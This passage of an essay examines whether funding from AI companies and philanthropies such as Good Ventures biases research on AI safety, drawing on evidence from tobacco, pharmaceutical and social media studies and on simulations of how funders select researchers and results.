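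OpenAI itself chooses which projects to fund in its $5 million programme on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), it promises to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". It is too early to know whether OpenAI will keep this promise, because it planned to pick the winners by mid-November and does not expect early findings until 2027. The promise would be tested if a grantee found that ChatGPT made lonely teenagers lonelier and then applied for more money.

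Much of the harshest criticism appears outside grantees' reports of their results. One long indictment of Anthropic, which effective altruists have discussed among themselves, accuses the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying against regulation, and urges its staff to decide in advance what evidence would make them quit. It also alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements once barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and that it backed down only after a public outcry over similar terms at OpenAI. Effective altruists' willingness to discuss these charges shows that they tolerate dissent, but not that their donors fund it. The severance allegation is also a warning to academics who take jobs at companies, since an employment contract can restrict what they say long after they leave.

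A convincing example for the funders would be a grantee who published something that lost the donor money or damaged its reputation, and then received another grant. None of these cases goes that far. Some grantees do criticise AI companies, so the funders can reject the claim that their money silences everybody, but they cannot yet show that a grantee could criticise the funders themselves as safely.

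### Access to models and company staff

AI companies can offer researchers access to the systems they own, which philanthropies cannot. Anthropic has argued that many of its most serious safety concerns might arise only in models near human level. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can spot mistakes. OpenAI makes a similar claim about research that needs its most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. But in announcing its gift to the Alignment Project, it conceded that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and it named conceptual and theoretical work among the things that independent teams should do. Such work includes most research in philosophy and law, and much of it in economics.

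OpenAI's terms for outside researchers have varied. According to its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered $10 million in 2023 for technical research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares the terms of those grants with those of OpenAI's 2026 programme on teenagers.

| | Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | Teen development grants, 2026 |
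|---|---|---|
| Total | $10 million | $5 million, with up to $1 million per project |
| Reports to OpenAI | A brief email every quarter | An interim update, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report |
| Publication | Expected at the end of the grant | Strongly encouraged, but not required |
| Contact with staff | A shared Slack group, with office hours planned | None promised |
| Preferences | Work relevant to aligning highly capable AI | Research that complements OpenAI's own agenda, and possibly studies of ChatGPT |

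Most of the 2023 terms were light. OpenAI asked applicants mainly for "great technical research". It also offered contact with its staff, which was useful to outsiders who would otherwise have had to guess which problems its researchers had already tried to solve. The graduate fellowship would give each student $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for research and computing, but OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, bypassing their universities. This would have spared students some bureaucracy but weakened the kind of institutional rules that limited what donors could do at Oxford.

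The 2026 terms let researchers decide whether to publish, and they may have good reasons not to publish a study that failed. But OpenAI gets a final report either way, so a finding that embarrasses the company could go to it and no one else. The final grant agreement may also contain conditions that are not in the public call. Publication matters more here than it did in 2023, because a study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers concerns a product that OpenAI already sells to the public. Two programmes on such different subjects don't establish a trend, especially as the terms of other companies' grants may be better or worse.

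The teen programme also does little to support the argument that academics need a company's data. OpenAI presumably knows more than anyone about how teenagers use ChatGPT, but the call does not offer researchers the company's records, and applicants must show that they can recruit their own participants. They would get money, which a foundation or government could also provide, and they would have to accept OpenAI's priorities to get it.

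Other programmes offer access that researchers could often buy. OpenAI launched NextGenAI in 2025 with 15 academic partners, including Harvard and Oxford. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*, the programme provides $50 million in grants, computing and use of OpenAI's models through the same kind of interface that the company sells to customers. This saves universities money but does not let them examine anything that OpenAI keeps private.

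The AI company Thinking Machines offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its platform, Tinker, to study models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company invites work on how such models fail and how to make them safer to release. It therefore funds the search for problems in the kind of model it publishes, although the credits also bring researchers onto its platform. Researchers with a copy of the weights can keep working after the credits run out, and other teams can repeat their experiments without asking permission. The credits don't include access to unreleased models or users' private conversations.

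## Whether funding changes research findings

Funders and their critics disagree about whether funding changes what researchers report, and the best evidence comes from outside AI. For decades, researchers have compared industry-funded and independent studies of tobacco smoke and of medicines. In both fields, the funded studies favored the funder more often, but the gap was far larger for tobacco, so the two fields suggest quite different things about how funding might affect AI safety research.

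### Passive smoking

Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, traces the tobacco companies' campaign to the 1950s, when they faced strong evidence that smoking was harmful. The companies wanted the public to think that scientists still disagreed, and Brandt argues that their plan depended on giving academics conflicts of interest. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced the companies' chief executives that they would gain more by paying for research than by avoiding it. This led to the Council for Tobacco Research.

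From the 1970s the dispute turned to passive smoking, which gave governments a reason to restrict smoking in public. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles on the subject. Review articles assess existing studies, so their authors had much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

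Barnes and Bero checked whether the difference could be explained by a review's quality, whether it was peer-reviewed, which disease it covered or when it was published. None of these mattered once they accounted for industry ties. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's later account of this work, reports that the odds of a no-harm conclusion were about 88 times higher for reviews with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The interval is so wide because only two of the reviews with ties found harm. The odds ratio also makes the gap sound bigger than it is. In percentages, 94% of the reviews with ties found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, a sevenfold difference.

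These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Bero describes teams of consultants whom the companies recruited around the world to criticise research on passive smoking, and some of them may have doubted the danger before they were paid. This hardly matters to a reader deciding how far to trust a review, because the financial tie predicts the conclusion either way. But an academic who wants to know how a grant would affect her own work needs to see what happened to particular studies after they received funding.

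Internal documents that lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release contain one such case. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The industry replied that some of his "non-smokers" had really smoked, and several companies paid for a study in Japan to support this argument. A law firm managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author. Years later, one of the original Japanese researchers, who had not known about the publication, went back to the data he had kept. He reported that the consultant had left out data that did not fit the argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. The 1995 paper disclosed financial support from tobacco companies but not who had run the study.

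*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a review, funded by the tobacco industry, whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. The academic reviewer kept his name on the review, and the changed conclusions reached parents and doctors. Defenders of such funding argue that academics keep the right to publish and to approve the final text, but these rights don't prevent a sponsor from influencing the findings when the researcher agrees to its changes.

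Tobacco companies are an extreme case, however, because they hid their part in research and suppressed results they disliked. One study they paid for found that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and congressional investigators discovered that someone had altered and fabricated its data. Nobody has shown that any funder of AI safety research has done anything similar, so medicine is probably a better guide to what happens when the funder is mostly honest.

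### Medicines

Researchers can measure the effect of funding on findings unusually well in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials name the funder, and that trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to combine their results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, brought together 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

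The table gives the main results. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
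| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | No grade given |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 | No grade given |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion, but the others form a consistent pattern. The most surprising result, in the last row, is that sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference on the other standard measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients they lost track of. A referee using the usual checklist would therefore rate a sponsored trial as highly as an independent one, or slightly higher, and would miss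 whatever made its results more favourable.

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, so a company will mostly pay for a large one when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed. But this cannot explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than the conclusions of other studies did. Researchers write their conclusions after seeing the data, and this stage leaves the most room for judgement.

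In surgery, the evidence that sponsored research is more often positive is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of surgery, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in that field. Five found the effect and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so the near-even split may reflect weak methods as much as a lack of bias among surgeons.

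In a more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023), results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry and in 85 of 106 (80%) funded jointly by industry and others. The difference may arise because a second funder restrains the company, or because companies pay alone for the drugs they are surest of. Doctors are also more likely to cite trials of drugs that work, which raises both figures.

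### How an honest study can favour the funder

A company can make its new painkiller look good without publishing anything false. It can test the drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the painkiller they already prescribe. If the company does use the older drug, it can give patients too low a dose, so that the older drug seems weak, or too high a dose, so that it seems to have worse side effects. It can also measure pain after a day or after a month, whichever makes the new drug look better.

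*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, gives examples of similar choices by social media companies. O'Connor is the philosopher who co-wrote the letter on disclosure. When X, then called Twitter, tested whether notes written by users slowed the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured only the sharing that happened after a note appeared, and found that the notes reduced it. But most sharing happens soon after something is posted, and the notes usually appeared later, so measuring all the sharing would have shown a much smaller benefit.

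A study can also be too short to detect harm. Nearly everyone already uses social media, so researchers usually ask volunteers to give it up for a few weeks. If years on a platform make someone depressed or politically extreme, a few weeks away may not undo the effect, and the platform will appear harmless.

The choice of statistical threshold also matters. Researchers calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the true effect were zero, and usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. In a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 0.1. In joint work with academics on the 2020 American election, the team tested many outcomes and adjusted for this, because some will look significant by luck. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value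 of 0.015 before the adjustment and 0.076 after it. The team therefore did not treat the result as significant, though it would have passed the limit Meta used for wellbeing. Each choice is defensible, and statisticians generally approve of the adjustment, but a possible harm had to meet a stricter test than the benefits did.

Companies can also decide what to publish. Bero reports that a German laboratory owned by Philip Morris never published studies suggesting that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. It did publish one suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. Meta employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no published work by the company on a measure that failed, although it has surely tried some.

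Scientists often address this problem by preregistering a study, which means publishing its plan before collecting data. The election project did this, but one of its papers disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre for research on automated decision-making, Meta's changes to the news feed probably caused the fall in misinformation that one of the experiments reported, and the company reversed them a few months afterwards. Meta says it told the researchers about the changes at the time. The result could mislead even if neither side lied, because the academics were comparing their volunteers with people whose news feed Meta was improving.

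*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of the dispute over these studies, notes that academics on such projects often rely on the company's own software to decide which posts count as political or untrustworthy. Other researchers cannot repeat the work without that software, and referees may not know that the academics used it.

Sometimes a sponsor does not need to influence a study, because it can fund researchers whose usual methods give results it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats, in which companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. The funding helped those scientists become leaders of the field, and they could have done so with complete integrity.

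Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these examples to support an argument. They did not sample studies and count how often companies made convenient choices, or check whether the companies' critics make opposite choices as often. A researcher who is sure that social media harms teenagers also has to pick an outcome and a time period. So the examples show how bias could enter research on technology, but not how large that bias is.

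### Industry ties in social media research

In January 2026 the same four researchers released a preprint with a count of industry ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, then searched public records for any author who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written a paper with one of their employees. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period for authors' interests, which was three to five years.

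| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles with at least one author who had a tie | 49% |
| Articles in which a reader could have found a tie | 20% |
| Articles declaring no competing interests whose authors did have a tie | 42% |
| Articles whose academic editor had a tie | 35% |
| Named referees who had a tie | 30% |

The first two rows explain the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), which repeats coverage in *Science*. A small group had most of the ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, but those with six or more of these articles almost always did. The top 10% accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration that the researchers found.

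Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that 80% of the articles had an author, editor or referee with a tie. This estimate is much less reliable because referees are normally anonymous. The researchers had to assume that each article had two referees and that the unnamed ones resembled the 82 who had agreed to be named.

The most common kind of tie in this study was a past collaboration, so a psychologist who had written one paper with a Microsoft researcher would count, even if the paper had nothing to do with social media. The average tie may therefore matter less than the word "influence" implies. But the study probably undercounts ties. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs that editors had posted, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

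The study tested which subjects authors with industry ties wrote about, but not whether they reached different conclusions. Authors with ties wrote more of the articles on why people share misinformation, which tend to examine users' behaviour, and fewer of the articles on how platforms' networks work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or just supported people whose interests already suited them. They leave comparing the findings of articles on the same subject to later research. They also found that articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention from other academics, journalists and policymakers, so any bias in those articles would spread further.

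These researchers declare their own interests in some detail. Google and Meta paid for conference accommodation for two of them, and Microsoft has given money and computing credits to a centre where they work. O'Connor is also campaigning for journals to require disclosure, and a finding that ties often go unreported helps her case. The researchers have understandably kept their data private because it would identify individuals, so nobody else can check whom they counted.

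### What carries over to AI safety

Nobody seems to have made the equivalent comparison for AI safety, by checking whether research funded by AI companies or effective-altruist philanthropies reaches different conclusions from other research. Abdalla and Abdalla counted computer scientists' ties to technology companies but did not compare the scientists' conclusions. Claims that this money has or hasn't biased the field's findings therefore rest on analogy.

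Comparing findings by funding source would be harder in AI safety than in medicine. Hundreds of drug trials test whether one treatment works better than another, and most name their funder. Work on AI safety includes experiments on models, mathematical proofs, legal proposals and philosophical arguments, so it is rare for many papers to address the same question. Philosophy journals have mostly not asked authors who funded their work, as O'Connor and Callender complain.

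It is also harder to say which result a funder of AI research wants than which result a drug company wants, since a drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company presumably wants its own model to look safe, but the philosopher Victor Kumar has suggested that it might also welcome warnings that make its technology look world-changing. It might also welcome findings that a rival's model misbehaves, or that a danger is serious if it claims to have the best protection against it. A philanthropist who made AI risk a priority has less reason to fear alarming results than evidence that the money went to the wrong cause. If company money made findings more reassuring and philanthropic money made them more alarming, the two biases could cancel out in a simple comparison of funded and unfunded papers. Researchers would have to analyse each funder separately and write down beforehand which result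 would suit it.

Organisations concerned about the harms of tobacco have also funded research on it. Bero expects every interest group to select evidence that fits its position, including public health groups, which she says are likely to emphasise harm. She thinks industries dominate the known examples partly because health groups have less to spend, and partly because lawsuits exposed the industries' files. The first reason does not apply to AI safety, where philanthropies are among the main funders. But the American Cancer Society and a Californian research programme on tobacco-related disease supported Bero's own work, and tobacco really is dangerous. A funder's wish for an alarming result is a reason to check that result, but it may still be right.

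Experiments on AI models leave as much room for choice as drug trials do. A team testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon can ask it a few simple questions, or spend weeks giving it extra training and better tools. The less effort the team makes, the safer the model will look. A team that expects models to be deceptive has the opposite temptation. It can design a situation in which lying is the easiest way for the model to complete its task, try many versions, and report the most striking one. In either case, readers need to know what else the team tried. A researcher with a new safety technique can also compare it with a weak older one, as a drug company can test its drug against a weak rival.

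Unpublished results are probably a worse problem in AI research than in medicine. Companies can test unreleased models as often as they like before deciding whether to involve outsiders, and grantees in OpenAI's programme on teenagers are not obliged to publish. Researchers who study ChatGPT's effects on its users also face the difficulties of social media research most directly, since OpenAI can change the product during an experiment.

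This evidence also bears on philosophy and law. The largest effect in any of these studies came from review articles, which assessed existing evidence and collected no new data. Much academic writing on AI safety does the same, and it leaves room for the choices Kumar described, such as how much space to give an objection. Scientists eventually established that passive smoking causes disease, which showed who had been wrong, but many philosophical questions will never be settled that way. A difference between the conclusions of funded and unfunded philosophers could therefore show that something was influencing one group without showing which group.

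A small study could still be worth doing. Researchers could choose a narrow question that many papers address, such as whether a common method of safety training reduces harmful answers, and check authors' CVs as well as their declarations for funding. People who could not see the authors' names would then judge each paper's conclusion. If AI company money had as large an effect as tobacco money, with 94% of one group and 13% of the other reaching the conclusion that suits the funder, a couple of dozen papers would probably be enough to detect it. If the effect were the size of that in medicine, where about 64% of sponsored studies favour the product if 50% of others do, the standard formula gives roughly 210 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few questions in AI safety have attracted that many papers, so researchers could soon rule out bias on the tobacco industry's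 scale but might need years to find out whether a milder bias exists.

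## Whether funding changes which questions are studied

Critics of effective-altruist philanthropy and critics of AI companies both worry about a selection effect, in which funders change a field by choosing which people and subjects to support. Nobody disputes that funders make such choices, but it is harder to establish whether those choices shift a whole field or only add to the work academics would have done anyway. Simulations show how a field could shift, while the evidence that AI research has done so is much weaker.

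### How an honest field can go wrong

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cited. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so a drug that steadied the heart seemed likely to prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse, and his colleagues judged treatments by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years and cost far less.

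Drug companies paid for studies of the quicker kind and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American regulator should assess the drugs. They didn't try to stop Lown's group. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were using the quick measure. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and one estimate was that they had caused at least tens of thousands of deaths. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before and after he took the companies' money.

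A sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced him unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot have that effect. Twenty researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs trials of the option she currently believes is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

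Each researcher also has her own method, so the success rates she measures differ slightly from the true ones. Some methods make the drug look more effective than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials. This reflects the fact that productive laboratories train more students.

The company's only rule is to pay for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money doesn't change what these researchers believe or which option they test. Even so, fairly small amounts made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made it less likely still. The money had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no basis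 for favoring some over others.

This is awkward for philosophers of science who recommend using a variety of methods to protect against bias, because variety gives the funder more methods to choose from. Variety made mistakes more common even when no company was involved.

The simulation unrealistically assumes that the company knows exactly how each method will perform. Other researchers later replaced this assumption with a funder that had to learn, by trial and error, which of 100 scientists produced results it liked. If methods varied enough, the funder still led the community to the wrong answer. A real company would have an easier task than the simulated funder, because it can read a scientist's published papers before offering a contract.

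### A worked example

A numerical example shows the same effect. Suppose ten laboratories study whether chatbots harm their users, and each writes two papers a year. Five use a method that finds harm in 80% of papers, perhaps by following heavy users for several years. The other five use a method that finds harm in 40%, perhaps by questioning volunteers after a week. A company then gives the second group grants that let each of its laboratories write six papers a year. Later, ten new laboratories replace the old ones and choose their methods in proportion to the number of papers already published using each.

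| Stage | Papers using the 80% method | Papers using the 40% method | Papers reporting harm | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 10 | 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| With the grants | 10 | 30 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Ten new laboratories, grants continue | 5 | 45 | 22 of 50 | 44% |
| Ten new laboratories, grants end | 5 | 15 | 10 of 20 | 50% |

In the third row, the new laboratories see one published paper using the 80% method for every three using the other, so on average 2.5 of them choose the 80% method and 7.5 choose the other. If the grants continued for another generation, the share reporting harm would fall to about 41%, and it would keep falling towards 40%, without anyone altering a result at any stage.

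If the grants end, the share stays at 50% instead of returning to 60%, because the new laboratories have already learned their methods. A funder can therefore influence research even after its grants end. The company could also truthfully say that the number of papers reporting harm rose from 12 to 20 after it started paying.

The example leaves open which method is better. If the 40% method were closer to the truth, the grants would have improved the literature, whatever the company's motives. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the drug is assumed to be worse, and in the real case a trial eventually showed that it was worse. Anyone who calls a shift in AI research a distortion needs a reason to think it favoured the wrong methods or questions.

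### Public agencies and philanthropies

Public funding can make the problem worse. In their model, Holman and Bruner added a public agency, based on the US National Science Foundation, that supported any researcher who ran at least 75 trials a round. Researchers began with between 50 and 100 trials. Someone with 60 would not have qualified on her own, but the company's money paid for another 20, so the agency rewarded her for being productive. The research community did worse than it had without the agency.

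The worked example gives the same result. Suppose a public agency can pay for ten more papers a year while the company's grants last. If the agency rewards the laboratories that publish most, all ten papers go to the group using the 40% method, and the share of papers reporting harm falls from 50% to 48%. If the agency shares the money equally among all ten laboratories, the share rises to 52%.

In a second version of the simulation, the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged a researcher's record, and this helped the community considerably. To copy this policy, an agency would need to know which parts of an applicant's record a company had funded. The disclosures that O'Connor and Callender want from philosophers would supply some of that information, so they could be useful however readers react to them.

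A version of the model without an all-knowing company adds a funder that chooses scientists at random. The company could then lead the field to the wrong answer only if scientists' methods varied more than was necessary without that funder. Under most actual proposals for research lotteries, funders would first remove weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. A philanthropist who has spent years deciding which subjects matter most would also be hard to persuade to use a lottery.

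These researchers wrote about industry, but their rules don't require the funder to want a profit. A philanthropist convinced that AI systems will deceive their makers could support the researchers whose experiments most often find deception. Their students would learn those experiments, and within a decade the field would report more deception even if the models had not changed. A government can shift a field in the same way by cancelling grants, as the US government did with research on misinformation.

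The differing priorities of AI safety's funders might partly offset one another, but they don't guarantee a balanced set of research questions, and funders sometimes want the same thing. An AI company and a philanthropist who fears human extinction may both prefer to fund work on aligning very powerful models, for quite different reasons, and neither may be eager to fund research on how employers use today's systems to reject job applicants.

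The simulations also apply better to the choice of methods than to the choice of subjects. A trial can show that a heart drug kills people, but no experiment can show how many philosophers should study extinction rather than biased hiring software. For subjects, the simulations explain how a funder's preference spreads to people who never took its money, but they cannot show whether one subject gets too much attention.

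### What policymakers hear about

Funders can also choose which research to publicise. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this with three kinds of agent. Scientists compare an old treatment that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better, and they share their results. Policymakers do no research, listen to some of the scientists, and initially doubt the new treatment. A propagandist wants policymakers to prefer the old treatment and chooses which genuine results to show them.

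The propagandist can mislead people using only genuine results, because small studies often point the wrong way by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will make it look worse than the old one. That falls to about 13% for studies with 100 patients, and to below one in a thousand for studies with 1,000. If 20 scientists each ran a ten-patient study of the new treatment, about five of the studies would mislead, and the propagandist would pass on only those five.

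In many runs the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger and when the treatments differed more. If they listened to a fixed number of scientists, they often did worse when the scientific community was larger, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from.

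In another version, the propagandist ran its own honest studies and published only the helpful ones. Its best tactic was to make the studies as small as possible. With money to test a treatment that works 55% of the time on 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly have given it nothing to publish.

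Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's research is often more effective than funding one's own, as well as cheaper and harder to detect. This gives some support to Callender's claim that a small minority of research can sway legislators. It also shows a limit of disclosure, because independently funded papers that industry shares to mislead have no industry funding to declare. Whoever chooses those papers for a briefing ought to disclose any industry ties.

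The policymakers in the simulation are more trusting than most real ones, who expect lobbyists to be selective. But well-meaning people can have a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reported one result from each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. A foundation that funds evenly balanced panels on a mostly settled question could slow policymakers in the same way.

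Selecting scientists and selecting results can reinforce each other, because a funder who supports scientists whose work helps it has more helpful papers to publicise. These papers can be sound. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding mattered a great deal to people who worked with asbestos, but it also let tobacco companies point to a cause of lung cancer other than smoking. An academic who takes an AI company's money to study how criminals misuse chatbots may be in Hueper's position, doing valuable work that draws attention away from what the company itself does.

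### What companies and universities publish about AI

A count of published research can show whether companies and universities study different things. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit in proportion to the number of authors from each.

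Safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' published research and 12% of universities'. Most of the companies' work in this area dealt with steps taken before a model's release, such as testing it and aligning it with what people want. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where everyday use of AI could cause harm. They found such words in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows less uniform results.

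| Area | Company papers, per 1,000 | University papers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

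Universities wrote about medicine, misinformation and finance more often than companies did. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, probably because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up. In the other four areas, the rates differ by at most one paper in a thousand. Companies would seem to have most to hide about persuasion and addiction, but universities wrote about them just as rarely. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so all the rates are probably too low.

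These figures do not measure the effect of funding, because Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by their authors' employers. A Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university author. If company money had already shifted professors' research towards companies' interests, the two columns would look more alike, and the comparison would understate the money's influence. The columns would also look alike if university and company researchers independently found the same problems interesting.

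The researchers suggest that the companies' priorities come from commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic future risks ahead of present ones. They think this philosophy spread from the companies to universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Their explanation covers both the companies' money and the philanthropists' ideas, but they have no grant data to test it.

They also point to the lack of access that Abdalla and Abdalla complained about. Companies seldom share their records of chatbot conversations, which may explain much of the universities' neglect. Whoever pays her salary, an academic can easily test a model's mathematics on her own computer, but she cannot easily find out whether an assistant makes its users dependent on it. In this case, a law or an agreement that opened the records would do more than a change of funder to change what is studied.

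Published papers are also an imperfect record of what companies study, since a company could study addiction closely without publishing any of that work. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

Company research appears to have more influence than university research on what other people study. Carnegie Mellon's 878 papers received 17,030 citations, while OpenAI's 64 papers received 17,709. Overall, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. If students choose subjects partly by looking at the papers everyone cites, companies can steer a field without giving any university a grant, as productive laboratories do in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Some papers are probably cited because they describe a famous product, and some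 of the citations will be critical.

Strauss and colleagues have their own priorities. They work on a project about disclosure by AI companies, and their finding of neglect supports their recommendation that companies open their records to outside researchers. They disclose funding from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Their data also stop in March 2025, and at least one company, OpenAI, has since given grants for research in a neglected area, how AI affects teenagers.

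### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures provided the clearest recent case of a philanthropy changing what it funds when it announced in 2024 that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, not enter new ones. The work it dropped made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. The foundation said it had expanded too fast and that each subject took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It also said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

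Good Ventures' statement did not list the subjects it would no longer fund, so readers inferred them from who had lost funding. The subjects included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision. Open Philanthropy said they had been interested in research on whether AI systems could have moral status, often called digital minds, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

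A cut of less than 5% can remove most of the money from a small subject. A member of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote a few months later that Good Ventures' grants for work on invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its research over the previous 18 months. Another funder had promised to support the insect work through 2026, but the other work had no secure funding. The same person guessed that the organisation had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience because of the change. It had replaced some of this money but had no long-term commitments.

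Discussing the decision at length with critics online, Dustin Moskovitz said that he generally thought the abandoned subjects were valuable, but that each one took up attention, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money. He thought work on digital minds could give people the idea that worries about AI safety depend on machines becoming conscious. He hoped another donor would fund that work and take on explaining it.

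Several readers suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz wasn't convinced or feared embarrassment. He replied that reputation was too narrow an explanation. Oliver Habryka, whose non-profit had also lost Open Philanthropy's support, argued that people who aim to control AI systems should ask whether those systems matter morally. He told Moskovitz that staff at Open Philanthropy had become more hesitant. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's word that there had been "a chilling effect", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

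His explanation is probably sincere, and it makes the selection effect easier to see. He had not judged the research bad or disliked its results, and he did not ask any grantee to change a conclusion. Research on digital minds lost its main funder because one donor had limited time and some doubts about how the work would look, and philosophers who wanted to study the subject could have done nothing about either.

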